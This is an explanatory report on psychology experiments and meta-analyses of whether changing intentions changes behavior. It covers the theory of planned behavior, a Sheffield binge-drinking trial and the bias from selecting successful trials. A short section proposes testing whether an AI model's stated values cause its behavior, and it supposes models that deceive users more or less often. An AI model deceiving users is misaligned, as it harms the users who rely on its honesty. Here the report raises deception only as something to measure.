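# Does Changing Intentions Change Behavior? The Human Experiments and Their Use as a Test of AI Endorsements

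## Intentions, behavior and why correlation is not enough

In social and health psychology, an intention is a person's decision or self-instruction to do something, such as exercise three times a week or attend a cancer screening. According to the US National Cancer Institute, most theories of health behavior treat intention as the best single predictor of what a person will do, and programs to get people to exercise, save energy or drink less often try to change their intentions first. Whether this works is a causal question. Surveys can show that people who intend to exercise do exercise more, but not that strengthening someone's intention would make her exercise more. Psychologists run experiments to test that. When Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 of them in 2006, they found that medium-to-large changes in intention led to small-to-medium changes in behavior. The same kind of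 experiment might also help test whether the values an AI system states affect what it does.

### What an intention is and how a questionnaire measures it

Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, define behavioral intentions as self-instructions or decisions to act, and distinguish them from goal intentions. "I intend to get fit" is a goal intention, while "I intend to engage in physical activity at least five times per week" is a behavioral intention. Only behavioral intentions are relevant here. A person can complete every planned session and still not get fit, because fitness also depends on her body.

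Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, distinguish an intention's level (how many sessions a person intends to do) from the degree of commitment (how determined the person is to do them). Icek Ajzen (1991), in the much-cited *Theory of planned behavior*, describes intentions as indicating how hard people are willing to try, which is closer to commitment.

Researchers cannot observe intentions directly, so they ask people about them. Ajzen's *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire* uses the example of patients recovering from surgery. The researcher first defines the behavior exactly, as exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. She then writes five or six statements for each thing she wants to measure. The intention statement opens with "I intend to exercise" and repeats the definition word for word, and the patient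 circles a number from 1 to 7 on a scale between "likely" and "unlikely". She tests the draft on a small pilot group and drops items that do not agree with the rest. Three months after patients complete the final questionnaire, she asks them whether they exercised that much, so the measure of behavior is also a self-report.

The wording of the two halves has to match. To predict donations to the Red Cross, a researcher should ask about donating to the Red Cross and not about giving money in general. Small mismatches also cost accuracy. Ajzen, Fishbein and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Attitudes on Behavior*, describe a study of physical activity by Courneya and McAuley that measured the same people's intentions in two ways. When participants gave the number of times they intended to exercise in the next four weeks, the answer correlated at .60 with the number they later reported.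 When they rated how likely they were to exercise, the correlation was .44. (A correlation, written *r*, is 0 where two measures have no linear relation and 1 where one predicts the other perfectly.)

### The reasoned-action theories

Psychologists turned to intentions after decades of evidence that attitudes predict behavior poorly. In the early 1930s the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled across the United States with a young Chinese couple, and virtually every hotel and restaurant served them courteously. He later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and almost all of those that answered said no. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk, which weakens the comparison. But in 1969 Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies and found that correlations between attitudes and actions rarely exceeded .30 and were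 often near zero.

Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen answered by asking about specific behaviors instead of general attitudes. In their theory of reasoned action, set out in 1975, an intention depends on the person's attitude toward the behavior (how favorably she evaluates doing it) and the subjective norm (the social pressure she perceives to do it or not). Ajzen later added perceived behavioral control (how easy or difficult she expects the behavior to be) and called the result the theory of planned behavior. Psychologists now often group the two theories under the name "reasoned action approach".

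The theories describe a causal chain from beliefs to intention to behavior. A surgical patient believes that exercise will speed her recovery, and she wants a speedy recovery, so her attitude is favorable. She thinks her doctor wants her to exercise, and she generally does what her doctor thinks she should, so the norm also favors exercise. She expects to have the strength for it. These three judgments together produce her intention, which is the immediate cause of her exercising. Everything else about her, such as her age, income, education or personality, affects her exercise mainly by affecting her beliefs. Her behavior is "reasoned" only in the sense that her intention follows consistently from her beliefs. Those beliefs can be wrong or even irrational, and she doesn't have to review them before each session.

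Both theories also hold that people can act on an intention only if the behavior is under their control, so intention should matter more where control is high. Researchers rarely know how much control someone really has, so they use the person's own estimate instead. On average, this estimate explains only about 2% of the variance in behavior (a measure of how much people differ from one another) beyond what intention explains. Among smokers trying not to smoke, it explained an additional 12%.

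If attitudes affect behavior only through intentions, then people with the same intention but different attitudes should behave alike. Survey data can test this, and Conner and Norman did so using pooled correlations. Attitude correlated at .30 with later behavior, and the correlation fell to .12 with intention held constant. Attitude's correlation with change in behavior fell from .14 to .04, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The second result fits the theory, while the first fits only partly. Neither establishes the direction of causation, because both are calculated from correlations.

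### What the correlations look like

Conner and Norman combined six meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier studies) covering condom use, exercise, driving, children's health and other behaviors. Across 465 studies, intention correlated with later behavior at *r* = .42, which means the two shared about 18% of their variance (the square of the correlation). The average correlations in the six meta-analyses ranged from .40 for health behaviors in general to .58 for driving. Sheeran and Webb cite a higher figure, .53, from an older review of 422 studies.

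In 239 studies, researchers also had data on people's past behavior. This allows a stricter test, the partial correlation, which measures how well intention predicts behavior after controlling for past behavior. Here the figure drops to .22, with the six averages between .15 and .38. The text of the review calls .22 a medium-to-large effect, but its abstract calls the relationship with behavior change small to medium, which seems more accurate. The cut-offs in the text (.02, .15 and .35) look like the ones the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed for a different quantity, *f*². On the usual scale for correlations, .10 is small and .30 is medium, so .22 falls between the two.

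Even .22 would be useful if it measured influence, but Ajzen and colleagues, two of whom founded the theory, concede that most research on it is correlational and gives no direct evidence of cause.

### How the correlation could arise without any influence

Suppose 500 adults rate in January how strongly they intend to exercise three times a week, then report in April how much they exercised, and the two answers correlate at .42. That correlation could arise in more than one way even if their intentions had no effect on their behavior.

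Some of the 500 live beside a park, work regular hours and have healthy knees. Exercise is easy for them, so they readily circle "likely" in January and then exercise more. Their circumstances produce both the intention and the exercise, so the two are correlated even if intention has no effect on exercise. A researcher can measure working hours and knee trouble and adjust for them, but not for anything she didn't think to measure.

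Others have been running for ten years. They have learned that they enjoy it and can manage it, which strengthens their intention to go on. Ajzen and colleagues accept this feedback as part of their theory, because performing a behavior gives a person new information about its results, what others expect and how hard it is. But after ten years the runners also have a habit, a route and friends who wait for them on Saturdays, and these might keep them running whatever answer they had circled. Data on students are consistent with this. Norman and Smith gave undergraduates a questionnaire twice, six months apart. The variables in the theory of planned behavior explained 41% of the variance in later exercise, and adding past exercise raised this to 54%.

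The partial correlation of .22 corrects for only some of this problem. One question about the past three months is a poor record of a ten-year history, and whatever it misses stays in the estimate and may look like an effect of intention. The adjustment can also remove too much. Past and later exercise are usually both reported as a count of sessions, so they agree partly because the questions are alike. In the Courneya and McAuley study, past and later activity correlated at .62. Holding the "how likely" measure of intention constant reduced this only to .55, whereas holding the intended number of sessions constant reduced it to .34. The remaining correlation therefore depended a good deal on how the researchers had phrased the question about intention.

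The answer in January may also have been a forecast rather than a decision. A woman who swims every Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday reads the statement about intending to exercise and circles "likely" because of her own record. Her forecast is a good one, so it will correlate with what she does in April, but persuading her to circle a higher number would change nothing about her week. The National Cancer Institute cites evidence from Davis and Warshaw that people often report what they expect to do when asked what they intend. In a meta-analysis of 154 studies of planned behavior, only 20 used pure intention questions, while 40 asked about expectations and 88 mixed the two. For condom use, expectations accounted for 18% of the variance in behavior and intentions for 19%. These similar figures are what one would find if both kinds of question mostly measured the same thing, but they don't show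 whether that thing is a decision or a forecast.

All six meta-analyses used prospective studies, which measure intention first and behavior afterwards. Exercise in April therefore can't have caused an intention reported in January, but something already present before January, such as a nearby park, ten years of running or a regular swimming routine, could have caused both.

### Random assignment, effect size, moderators and mediators

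An experimenter gets around these problems by choosing at random whose intention she tries to strengthen. In this procedure, called random assignment, she tosses a coin for each of the 500. Those who get heads receive a treatment, say a leaflet that argues for regular exercise, and those who get tails receive nothing. The result of the toss doesn't depend on parks, knees or running careers, so on average the two groups will be alike in these respects and in those nobody measured. If the group with the leaflet then exercises more, by a margin too large to be luck, the leaflet caused the difference. Small groups can still differ by luck, which is one reason psychologists pool the results of many experiments.

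Researchers report the size of such a difference as *d*, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals vary around their group's average. If the leaflet group exercises 2.5 times a week, the other group 2.0 times, and the standard deviation is 1.25, then *d* = (2.5 − 2.0) / 1.25 = 0.4. If both groups follow a bell curve, this means the average person in the leaflet group exercises more than about 66% of the other group. Because the division removes the units, a researcher can compare a change on a seven-point intention scale with a change in weekly sessions, or average the results of a trial that counted gym visits with those of one that counted cigarettes. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but these labels don't measure practical importance. A small *d* on a behavior that prevents deaths may matter more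 than a large one on a trivial behavior.

A moderator is a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. The leaflet might have a large effect on people with free evenings and none on people who work two jobs, in which case free time moderates its effect. Actual control is a moderator in the reasoned-action theories.

A mediator is a variable through which a treatment produces its effect. The experimenter hopes that the leaflet strengthens intentions and that stronger intentions lead to exercise, which would make intention the mediator. But the coin flip randomized only who got the leaflet, not who formed an intention. People may also have become more confident after reading the leaflet, or learned from it that the pool opens at six, and either could lead to more exercise without any change in what they intended.

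Brubaker and Fowler played male college students a taped message, written to fit the theory, that encouraged them to examine themselves for testicular cancer. More of these students went on to do so than in a group that heard only information or a group that heard nothing. In a statistical model, the effect ran from beliefs to attitudes, norms and perceived control, then to intentions, and then to behavior, as the theory describes. The comparison between groups is evidence that the tape increased self-examination. But the last step in the model, from intention to self-examination, still rests on a correlation among the students, so it has the same problems as the exercise survey.

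### The same question about an AI system

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can make statements about their own values, such as that they value honesty or would refuse to help with a fraud. In this report, an endorsement is a first-person statement by an AI system that it holds a value or would act in a certain way. The term does not assume that the system has any underlying value or intention. If models that endorse honesty also deceived users less often, that correlation would be open to the same doubts as the one between intention and exercise. The same training examples could have produced both the endorsement and the honest behavior without either influencing the other, or training could have taught the model to accurately describe behavior it already showed. To test whether the endorsement itself affects behavior, an experimenter would have to change the endorsement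 in one model, leave a comparable model untreated, and then measure the behavior of both.

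## The experimental design and the 2006 meta-analysis

In an experiment on intentions, the researcher first randomly assigns people to two groups. One group gets a treatment meant to strengthen the intention, while the other, the control group, gets no treatment or an irrelevant one. The researcher then measures everyone's intentions to see whether the treatment worked, a step called a manipulation check. Later, she measures behavior and compares the groups.

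### A trial with new university students

Norman, Cameron and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized controlled trial of a brief online intervention*, used this design to try to reduce binge drinking among students who were about to start university. They defined a binge as eight or more units of alcohol in one session for men, and six or more for women. (A British unit is 8 grams of pure alcohol, and a pint of ordinary beer contains a little over two.) The researchers aimed to weaken the intention to binge drink, but the logic is the same as for strengthening an intention. The trial ran at the University of Sheffield from September 2014 to March 2015, according to its entry in the public ISRCTN register, *A brief online psychosocial intervention to reduce binge drinking*. The researchers had registered it in July 2014, before any student took part.

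Three weeks before the start of term, the researchers emailed an invitation to 5,832 new undergraduates. Of these, 2,951 answered questions about themselves and their drinking, and the researchers randomly assigned them to eight groups of about 369. Each group received a different combination of three treatments, from none to all three. In the first treatment, students read messages about binge drinking. In the second, they rated themselves on 32 positive traits, such as keeping their word, because people who have just thought about their strengths may be less defensive about health advice. In the third, they wrote up to three if-then plans for avoiding a binge, such as "If I feel pressure to drink, I will say I have something important to do and leave."

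This is a factorial design, which lets researchers test every treatment on the same students. Half of the students got the messages, and the two halves had equal numbers doing the traits exercise and equal numbers writing plans. The other two tasks therefore don't distort a comparison between everyone who read the messages and everyone who didn't. Before looking at the treatment results, the researchers checked whether the eight groups were alike at the start and found no significant differences in age, gender, ethnicity or drinking.

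An earlier study had identified beliefs associated with new students' intentions to binge drink. The researchers wrote a message of 200 to 260 words about each of three: that binge drinking is fun, that it harms one's studies, and that having friends who binge drink makes one more likely to do so. The message about fun suggested other ways to meet people, such as joining societies. The message about studies described missed lectures and poorer thinking, and the one about friends pointed out that most students don't binge drink regularly. Each message was followed by a video of about a minute in which students discussed the same issue.

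Immediately afterwards, all the students answered two questions about their intentions, one of which was "Do you intend to engage in binge drinking at university?", on a scale from 1 (definitely do not) to 7 (definitely do). They answered the same questions again after one month and after six months at university. Across the three occasions, the students who had read the messages averaged 3.03 and the others 3.55. The difference of 0.52, divided by a standard deviation of about 1.9, gives *d* = 0.27, a small but statistically significant effect.

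Without this check, the researchers could not have interpreted a result in which the students who read the messages drank as much as everyone else. The messages might have left the students' intentions unchanged, in which case the trial would not have tested whether intentions matter. Or the messages might have weakened their intentions without reducing their drinking, which would be evidence against the theory.

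A manipulation check can only detect a change in people's answers. A student who has just read three messages against binge drinking can guess which answer the researchers hope for, and she may circle it without changing her intentions. The difference in answers was still there six months later, which makes politeness a less likely explanation, although the students were still answering the same researchers.

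The messages changed students' beliefs as well as their intentions. Students who had read them thought binge drinking less fun (*d* = 0.22), worse for their studies (*d* = 0.40), and less common among other students (*d* = 0.56). The last difference was twice as large as the change in intention. A student who learns that few others binge drink might drink less without having decided to.

The researchers measured behavior by contacting the students after one week, one month and six months at university. At the first contact, the students listed what they drank on each day of their introductory week. At the later two, they listed what they drank on each day of a typical week. The researchers converted the answers into units of alcohol. The table shows average intentions and average drinking, with the drinking figures adjusted for how much each student drank before the trial. The first column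 gives the intentions students reported straight after the messages and the drinking they reported for their first week.

| | First measurement | One month | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to binge drink (1–7), no messages | 3.48 | 3.52 | 3.64 |
| Intention to binge drink (1–7), messages | 2.89 | 3.03 | 3.17 |
| Units per week, no messages | 24.7 | 13.8 | 14.6 |
| Units per week, messages | 22.4 | 12.2 | 11.4 |
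| Binges per week, no messages | 1.55 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Binges per week, messages | 1.43 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

Over the three follow-ups, students who had read the messages drank an average of 15.3 units a week and the others 17.7, a difference of about a pint of beer a week (*d* = 0.20, with a standard deviation of about 12 units). For the number of binges, *d* was 0.17. At six months the students filled in a standard screening questionnaire for alcohol problems. Among those who had read the messages, 48.1% had scores that indicated possibly harmful drinking, compared with 55.5% of the others. The traits exercise and the if-then plans did not reduce drinking overall. The traits exercise may have weakened the messages' effect, because the messages reduced binges only among students who had not done the exercise (0.88 a week with the messages, 1.19 without). Among students who had done it, both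 groups averaged 1.11.

The trial's main weakness is dropout. The final sample had 657 students, fewer than a quarter of those randomized. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but they can become different if different kinds of people leave each group. For example, if heavy drinkers who disliked the messages stopped answering, the message group's average drinking would fall even if nobody had changed. Students who dropped out drank slightly more at the start than those who stayed (8.4 units a week against 7.4).

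Norman and colleagues therefore repeated the six-month comparison with statistical estimates in place of the missing answers. They made five sets of estimates, covering all 2,682 students who had completed the first session. The difference in drinking fell from 3.2 units a week to about 1 and was statistically significant in three of the five sets. The researchers describe these results as broadly consistent with their original ones. The direction is the same, but the effect is only about a third of the size. All the drinking figures are also self-reported, so students who remembered the messages may have understated what they drank.

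In trials of this kind, a message that changes intentions doesn't always change drinking. In another trial with new students, Norman, Webb and Millings again found that such messages weakened intentions to binge drink, but attributed the fall in binges to if-then plans, which had made no overall difference in the Sheffield trial described above. Because results vary this much, a single trial can't show how far behavior generally follows intention.

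### How Webb and Sheeran chose and pooled the trials

Webb and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, covers 47 experimental tests. To be included, a test had to assign participants at random to a treatment or a comparison condition, produce a statistically significant difference in intentions, and measure behavior afterwards. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty. The binge-drinking trial came out too late for the meta-analysis, but it would have qualified.

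The requirement that a treatment change intentions is unusual. Most meta-analyses of treatments include those that failed, because they measure how well the treatment works. Webb and Sheeran wanted to know what happens to behavior once an intention has changed, and a trial that leaves intentions unchanged can't show that. Because their averages leave out treatments that did little to change intentions, the averages overstate what a typical attempt to change intentions achieves.

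The 47 tests covered both health-promoting behaviors, such as exercise, and health-risk behaviors, such as smoking. Some participants were students and others were not. Researchers recorded behavior objectively in some tests and relied on participants' reports in others. They followed some people for less than about three months and others for longer. Webb and Sheeran noted these differences for each test to examine which of them made the effect on behavior larger or smaller.

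For each test, Webb and Sheeran had two values of *d*, one for the difference in intentions and one for the difference in behavior. The binge-drinking trial, for example, would have contributed 0.27 for intention and 0.20 for units drunk. They averaged the intention values and the behavior values separately.

Meta-analysts normally give large trials more weight when they pool results, because chance affects small trials more. If *d* = 0.2 in a trial of 900 people and *d* = 0.8 in a trial of 100, the simple average is 0.5, but the average weighted by trial size is 0.26.

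### What they found

On average, the treatments increased intentions by *d* = 0.66 and changed behavior by *d* = 0.36. Researchers assigned people at random in all 47 tests, so the difference in behavior is good evidence that the treatments affected what people did. Random assignment doesn't establish whether they did so by changing intentions. Webb and Sheeran tested this statistically and found that the change in intentions accounted for only part of the effect.

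The 2006 meta-analysis also compared each trial's effect on intentions with its effect on behavior. If changing intentions changes behavior, trials that changed intentions more should also have changed behavior more. According to Conner and Norman, the two effects correlated at *r* = .57, so differences in how much the trials changed intentions accounted for about a third of the differences in how much they changed behavior (.57 squared is .32).

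This correlation is weaker evidence than the randomized comparisons it draws on, because researchers randomly assigned people to groups within each trial, but the strength of the treatment was not randomly assigned across trials. Suppose one team gave people a leaflet and another added a weekly phone call and a free gym pass. The second treatment would probably produce stronger intentions and more exercise. But the gym pass would make exercise easier even for people whose intentions had not changed, and the two effects would still rise together across the trials. The .57 is what one would expect whether intentions drive behavior or intensive programs change both.

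### Which treatments changed intentions most

Webb and Sheeran recorded which techniques each treatment used and compared how far they changed intentions. Only incentives had a large effect, with *d* above 0.80. Several other techniques had medium effects, above 0.50:

- encouragement, pressure or support from other people
- material that made people aware of a risk
- information about the behavior and its results
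- questions about the material that people had read
- a specific goal or target
- a plan for when and how to act
- changes to people's surroundings

The messages in the binge-drinking trial combined information, material about risk and advice on social pressure. Their effect on intentions (0.27) was well below these averages. However, the averages come only from trials that changed intentions significantly, and most of the treatments in those trials combined several techniques.

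Conner and Norman describe a study in which 105 specialists rated 61 techniques for changing behavior. At least 80% of them agreed that six of the techniques, including incentives, goal setting and signing a contract, should change intentions. This partly matches the results of the meta-analysis. But when another team reviewed 277 published programs to see which techniques their designers had linked to intentions, none of the six appeared more often than expected by chance. The designers had instead relied on information about health consequences and about what other people approve of.

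The result for incentives needs careful interpretation because incentives may affect behavior directly, as well as through intentions. If a researcher pays people to go to the gym, they will probably say they intend to go, and many will go. But the payment may get them there regardless of the intention they reported. The technique that changes intentions most is therefore not necessarily the best one for testing whether intentions affect behavior.

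### What 0.66 and 0.36 mean in practice

If intentions follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, a *d* of 0.66 means that about 75% of the treated group have a stronger intention than the average person in the control group. Without the treatment, 50% would, so the treatment puts about 25 more people in every 100 above that average.

For behavior, a *d* of 0.36 means that about 64% of treated people end up above the control group's average, compared with 50% of the control group. The two groups still overlap a great deal. A randomly chosen treated person would have done more of the behavior than a randomly chosen untreated person about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

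In the binge-drinking trial, the standard deviation was about 1.9 points on the seven-point intention scale and 12 units of alcohol a week for drinking. A treatment with the average effects in the meta-analysis would therefore have lowered intentions by about 1.25 points and drinking by about 4.3 units a week, or roughly two pints of beer.

The percentages are approximate because many behaviors don't follow a bell curve. In the binge-drinking trial, more than a third of the students did not drink at all at the start, while others drank a lot, so the average of about 8 units a week was a poor guide to what a typical student drank. With data like these, the share of people above the control average could differ noticeably from 64% even if *d* were exactly 0.36.

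To compare the experiments with the surveys, one has to express both on the same scale. When two groups are the same size, the formula for converting *d* into a correlation is

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4)

For behavior, this gives 0.36 / √(0.13 + 4) = .18, the correlation between being in the treated group and how much of the behavior a person performed. Its square is .03, so receiving the treatment accounts for about 3% of the variance in behavior.

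### Why the surveys give a much larger figure

Intention accounted for far more of the variance in behavior in the surveys than in the experiments. The survey figure was 18% at the average correlation of .42 and 28% at the older figure of .53. Several psychologists have taken this gap as a sign that intentions matter less than surveys suggest. Prestwich, Sheeran and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation intentions*, conclude from the 47 experiments that intentions influence behavior but control it less than the correlational studies had implied. McDermott (2016) cites the same 28% and calls the experimental evidence that intention changes behavior "less convincing".

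But the 28% and the 3% measure different things. In a survey, some people have no intention of exercising, some are determined to exercise daily, and most fall in between. The 28% describes how closely these differences in intention match differences in exercise. The 3% comes from experiments, which compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. The treatment raises the whole group's intentions somewhat, but nearly all of the original differences between people remain.

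The size of the change in intention matters too. By the same formula, a *d* of 0.66 is a correlation of .31, so the treatments accounted for only about 10% of the variance in intentions. Suppose the treatments affected behavior only through intention, and the whole survey correlation of .53 was causal. Intention accounts for 28% of the variance in behavior, so the treatments should account for about 28% of 10%, or about 3%. In terms of *d*, the predicted effect on behavior is .53 × 0.66 = 0.35, and Webb and Sheeran found 0.36. With the lower survey correlation of .42, the prediction is only 0.28.

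The drop from 28% to 3% is roughly what one would expect from treatments that change intentions by a moderate amount, even if the survey correlation were entirely causal. The drop alone is therefore not evidence that intentions affect behavior less than the surveys suggest.

The match doesn't show that the surveys were right either. The calculation assumes that the treatments changed behavior only by changing intentions, and they probably didn't. In 15 other trials, treatments that didn't significantly change intentions still changed behavior a little (*d* = 0.20). If some of the 0.36 arose the same way, intention accounts for less of it, and the surveys do overstate intention's influence.

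## Later meta-analyses and the effect of selecting successful trials

Some later reviews kept Webb and Sheeran's rule of including only trials that had first changed intentions. Rhodes and Dickau (2012), in *Experimental evidence for the intention-behavior relationship in the physical activity domain*, applied it to exercise, and McDermott, Oliver and colleagues (2016), in *Effective techniques for changing physical activity and healthy eating intentions and behaviour*, applied it to exercise and diet. Sheeran and colleagues (2016) selected trials one step earlier in the causal chain. They included trials that had significantly changed people's attitudes, sense of social norms or self-efficacy (confidence that they can perform the behavior), then measured the effects on intentions and behavior. *How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions* (2016), by Steinmetz and colleagues, pooled treatments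 based on the theory of planned behavior, whether or not they had worked.

The table gives the average effects as *d*. The last column is the effect on behavior divided by the effect on intention, so 0.50 would mean behavior changed half as much as intention.

| Review | What it pooled | Intention | Behavior | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran (2006) | 47 trials that changed intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
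| Rhodes and Dickau | 11 exercise trials that changed intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| McDermott and colleagues | 29 exercise or diet treatments that changed intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| The same, exercise only | | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| The same, diet only | | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Sheeran's team (2016) | 87 treatments that changed attitudes | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| Steinmetz and colleagues | 123 treatments, no filter (70 for intention) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.47 |

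### Exercise and diet

Rhodes and Dickau searched the literature up to December 2010 and found 1,033 possibly relevant records, of which 11 met their criteria. The treatments had a smaller effect on intentions than those in the 2006 meta-analysis, and a much smaller effect on behavior. The effect on behavior was *d* = 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true values that fit the data) of 0.06 to 0.23. With an effect of that size, about 56% of the treated group would be above the control group's average. If the standard deviation of weekly exercise is 1.25 sessions, the effect is about one extra session every five weeks.

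Rhodes and Dickau concluded that the effect may be too small to have practical value, and that surveys had probably exaggerated the influence of intention. Whether the effect is too small depends on the treatment, since one extra session every five weeks would be a poor result for months of personal coaching but a reasonable one for a leaflet.

Their numbers don't fully support their conclusion about surveys. In the same calculation as for the 2006 trials, the lower survey correlation of .42 predicts a change in behavior of .42 × 0.45 = 0.19, which is inside their confidence interval. The higher correlation of .53 predicts a change of 0.24, just outside it. The exercise trials therefore count against the higher survey correlation but are compatible with the lower one.

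Across the same 11 trials, the effect on intention and the effect on behavior correlated at *r* = .50, close to the .57 from 2006. Conner and Norman find this encouraging, but 11 trials are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. If each trial counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.14 to .85, so the true relationship could be very strong or absent.

McDermott and colleagues searched up to January 2016 and found a larger set of 25 reports covering 23 studies, with between 43 and 1,011 participants each. Their overall averages are close to those of the 2006 meta-analysis. However, they included some trials that did not assign people strictly at random, so their result is slightly weaker evidence of causation.

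They also compared exercise with diet. The effect on intentions did not differ significantly between the two, but the effect on behavior was significantly larger for diet (0.59) than for exercise (0.29). Two reviews have now found that exercise responds less than other behaviors, perhaps because it takes time and effort that a change of diet does not.

In this review, treatments that told people about the general consequences of a behavior changed intentions more than treatments that did not (0.85 against 0.54), but the two had about the same effect on behavior (0.40 against 0.42). Treatments that had people plan for relapses changed intentions much less than those that did not (0.37 against 0.77), and again behavior hardly differed (0.43 against 0.39). These results fit poorly with the idea that treatments change behavior mainly by changing intentions, because we would then expect the differences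 in intention to carry over at least partly to behavior.

This evidence is limited. Only 11 treatments gave general information and only 10 included planning for relapse. The average treatment also combined about five techniques, so other techniques may have masked the differences. Nearly all the participants had strong intentions to start with, and only three studies recruited people whose intentions were low.

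### Starting from attitudes, norms and self-efficacy

Sheeran et al. (2016) pooled 87 treatments that had changed attitudes, 21 that had changed norms and 109 that had changed self-efficacy. Intentions rose by nearly the same amount in each group, with effect sizes of 0.48, 0.49 and 0.51. These results provide experimental support for the first link in the reasoned-action theories, from beliefs to intention.

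The treatments that changed attitudes also changed behavior by 0.38, more than the surveys would predict from the change in intention alone (.42 × 0.48 = 0.20, or 0.25 with the higher correlation). In McDermott and colleagues' trials, the average change in behavior was 0.41, also more than the 0.27 to 0.34 that the surveys predict. These treatments probably also changed behavior by means other than changing intentions.

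According to Conner and Norman, the attitude trials with better randomization and blinding (keeping people unaware of which group they are in) had larger effects on behavior. This is evidence against a common criticism of research like this, that careless trials produce most of the effect.

Conner and Norman conclude from these reviews that changing intentions causes a modest change in behavior. They admit that the effect may look disappointing at first, but argue that it should be compared with the alternatives. They cite a 2022 analysis suggesting that nudges (small changes in how choices are presented) may have no effect on behavior. They also note that most of the trials concern health, so the averages may not apply to voting, shopping or saving energy.

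Their 2025 review still describes the 2006 meta-analysis as the most comprehensive on the question. Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, describe a large preregistered meta-analysis of exercise studies that is now under way. It will test whether questions predict a behavior better when they match it more exactly, not whether changing an intention changes what people do.

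### How the filter widens the gap

McDermott and colleagues excluded 28 reports because the treatment had not changed intentions significantly, and kept 25. Excluding such a large share of the trials can change the average substantially.

Some of that effect is deliberate, because the filter is meant to remove treatments that don't change intentions. But a trial can also pass or fail by luck, and trials that pass by luck overstate how much intentions changed.

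Suppose that a message truly raises intentions by *d* = 0.30 and behavior by *d* = 0.20. Many teams test it, each with 50 people in the treatment group and 50 in the control group. Chance makes the measured effect vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of about 0.20. The measured effect on intentions is statistically significant only if it is at least 1.96 × 0.20, or about 0.39. That is higher than the true effect, so a trial reaches significance only when chance raises its measured effect. About 32 trials in 100 would reach significance, and their average measured effect on intentions would be 0.52.

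If chance errors in measuring behavior were independent of chance errors in measuring intention, the average effect on behavior in these 32 trials would still be 0.20. A reviewer would report 0.52 for intention and 0.20 for behavior, and might conclude that less than half of the change in intention carried over to behavior, when the true share was two-thirds.

In practice the errors are related, because the same people supply both measurements. If the treatment group happens to include more people who were already keen to exercise, it will report stronger intentions and also exercise more. The errors in the two effects correlate about as strongly as intention and behavior do among individuals. With a correlation of .42, a trial that overstates the change in intention by 0.22 will on average overstate the change in behavior by .42 × 0.22, or about 0.09. The reviewer would then find effects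 of 0.52 on intention and 0.29 on behavior. The gap between them is narrower than it would be if the errors were unrelated, but still more than twice its true size.

The table repeats the calculation for other trial sizes, with the same true effects of 0.30 and 0.20 and the same correlation of .42.

| People per group | Smallest significant effect on intention | Trials that pass | Average effect on intention | Average effect on behavior |
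|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.55 | 18% | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.39 | 32% | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 56% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 85% | 0.33 | 0.21 |

The distortion is severe in small trials and nearly gone at 200 people per group. Meta-analysts reduce it by giving large trials more weight. Adjusting for each person's intentions and behavior before the trial, as McDermott and colleagues did where they had the data, also helps because it removes some of the chance differences between groups.

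The filter also inflates the effect on behavior. Random assignment keeps the average of all the trials unbiased, but not the average of trials selected by their results. Suppose the message changed people's answers to the intention questions by 0.30 but did not change their behavior. Among the trials with 50 people per group that passed the filter, behavior would still appear to change by about 0.09.

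An error of that size matters little for the 2006 average of 0.36, but selecting successful trials could account for a good part of Rhodes and Dickau's 0.15 if the trials they analyzed were small.

Webb and Sheeran's data give some idea of how much the filter matters. In the 15 trials that failed it, intentions changed by only 0.07 and behavior by 0.20. If these trials count equally with the 47 that passed, the averages are about 0.52 for intention and 0.32 for behavior. The gap between the two shrinks by a third, and the ratio of behavior change to intention change rises from 0.55 to 0.62. Including every failed trial would probably shrink the gap further, since Webb and Sheeran were mainly looking for successful ones.

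### Reviews without the filter

Steinmetz and colleagues found an average effect on intention of 0.34, about half the 2006 figure. In 2018, Knittle and colleagues found an even smaller effect, 0.17, across 77 exercise studies. Conner and Norman don't make clear whether those studies had to show a significant change in intentions to be included. Such a requirement seems unlikely, because a trial needs about 270 people in each group for an effect of 0.17 to be significant, and most exercise trials are smaller.

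*How Effective are Behavior Change Interventions* found an average effect of 0.50 on behavior, which was larger than the effect on intention. This doesn't mean that intentions are unusually powerful, partly because the intention average comes from only 70 of the 123 treatments, so the two averages may describe partly different trials. The effect on intention also depended on the type of treatment. Treatments that aimed to motivate people changed intentions by 0.51 and those that tried to persuade them by 0.35, but planning exercises changed intentions by only 0.10. Planning is meant to help people act on intentions they already have, so it could easily change behavior without changing intentions.

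A 2019 meta-analysis by Rhodes and colleagues covered treatments meant to change how people feel about exercise, such as whether they expect to enjoy it. Across 32 studies, the treatments improved these feelings with an effect size of 0.43. In the 14 studies that also measured exercise, the effect on exercise was 0.38. This is more than twice the 0.15 that Rhodes and Dickau found in trials that changed intentions, so effects on exercise are not always that small.

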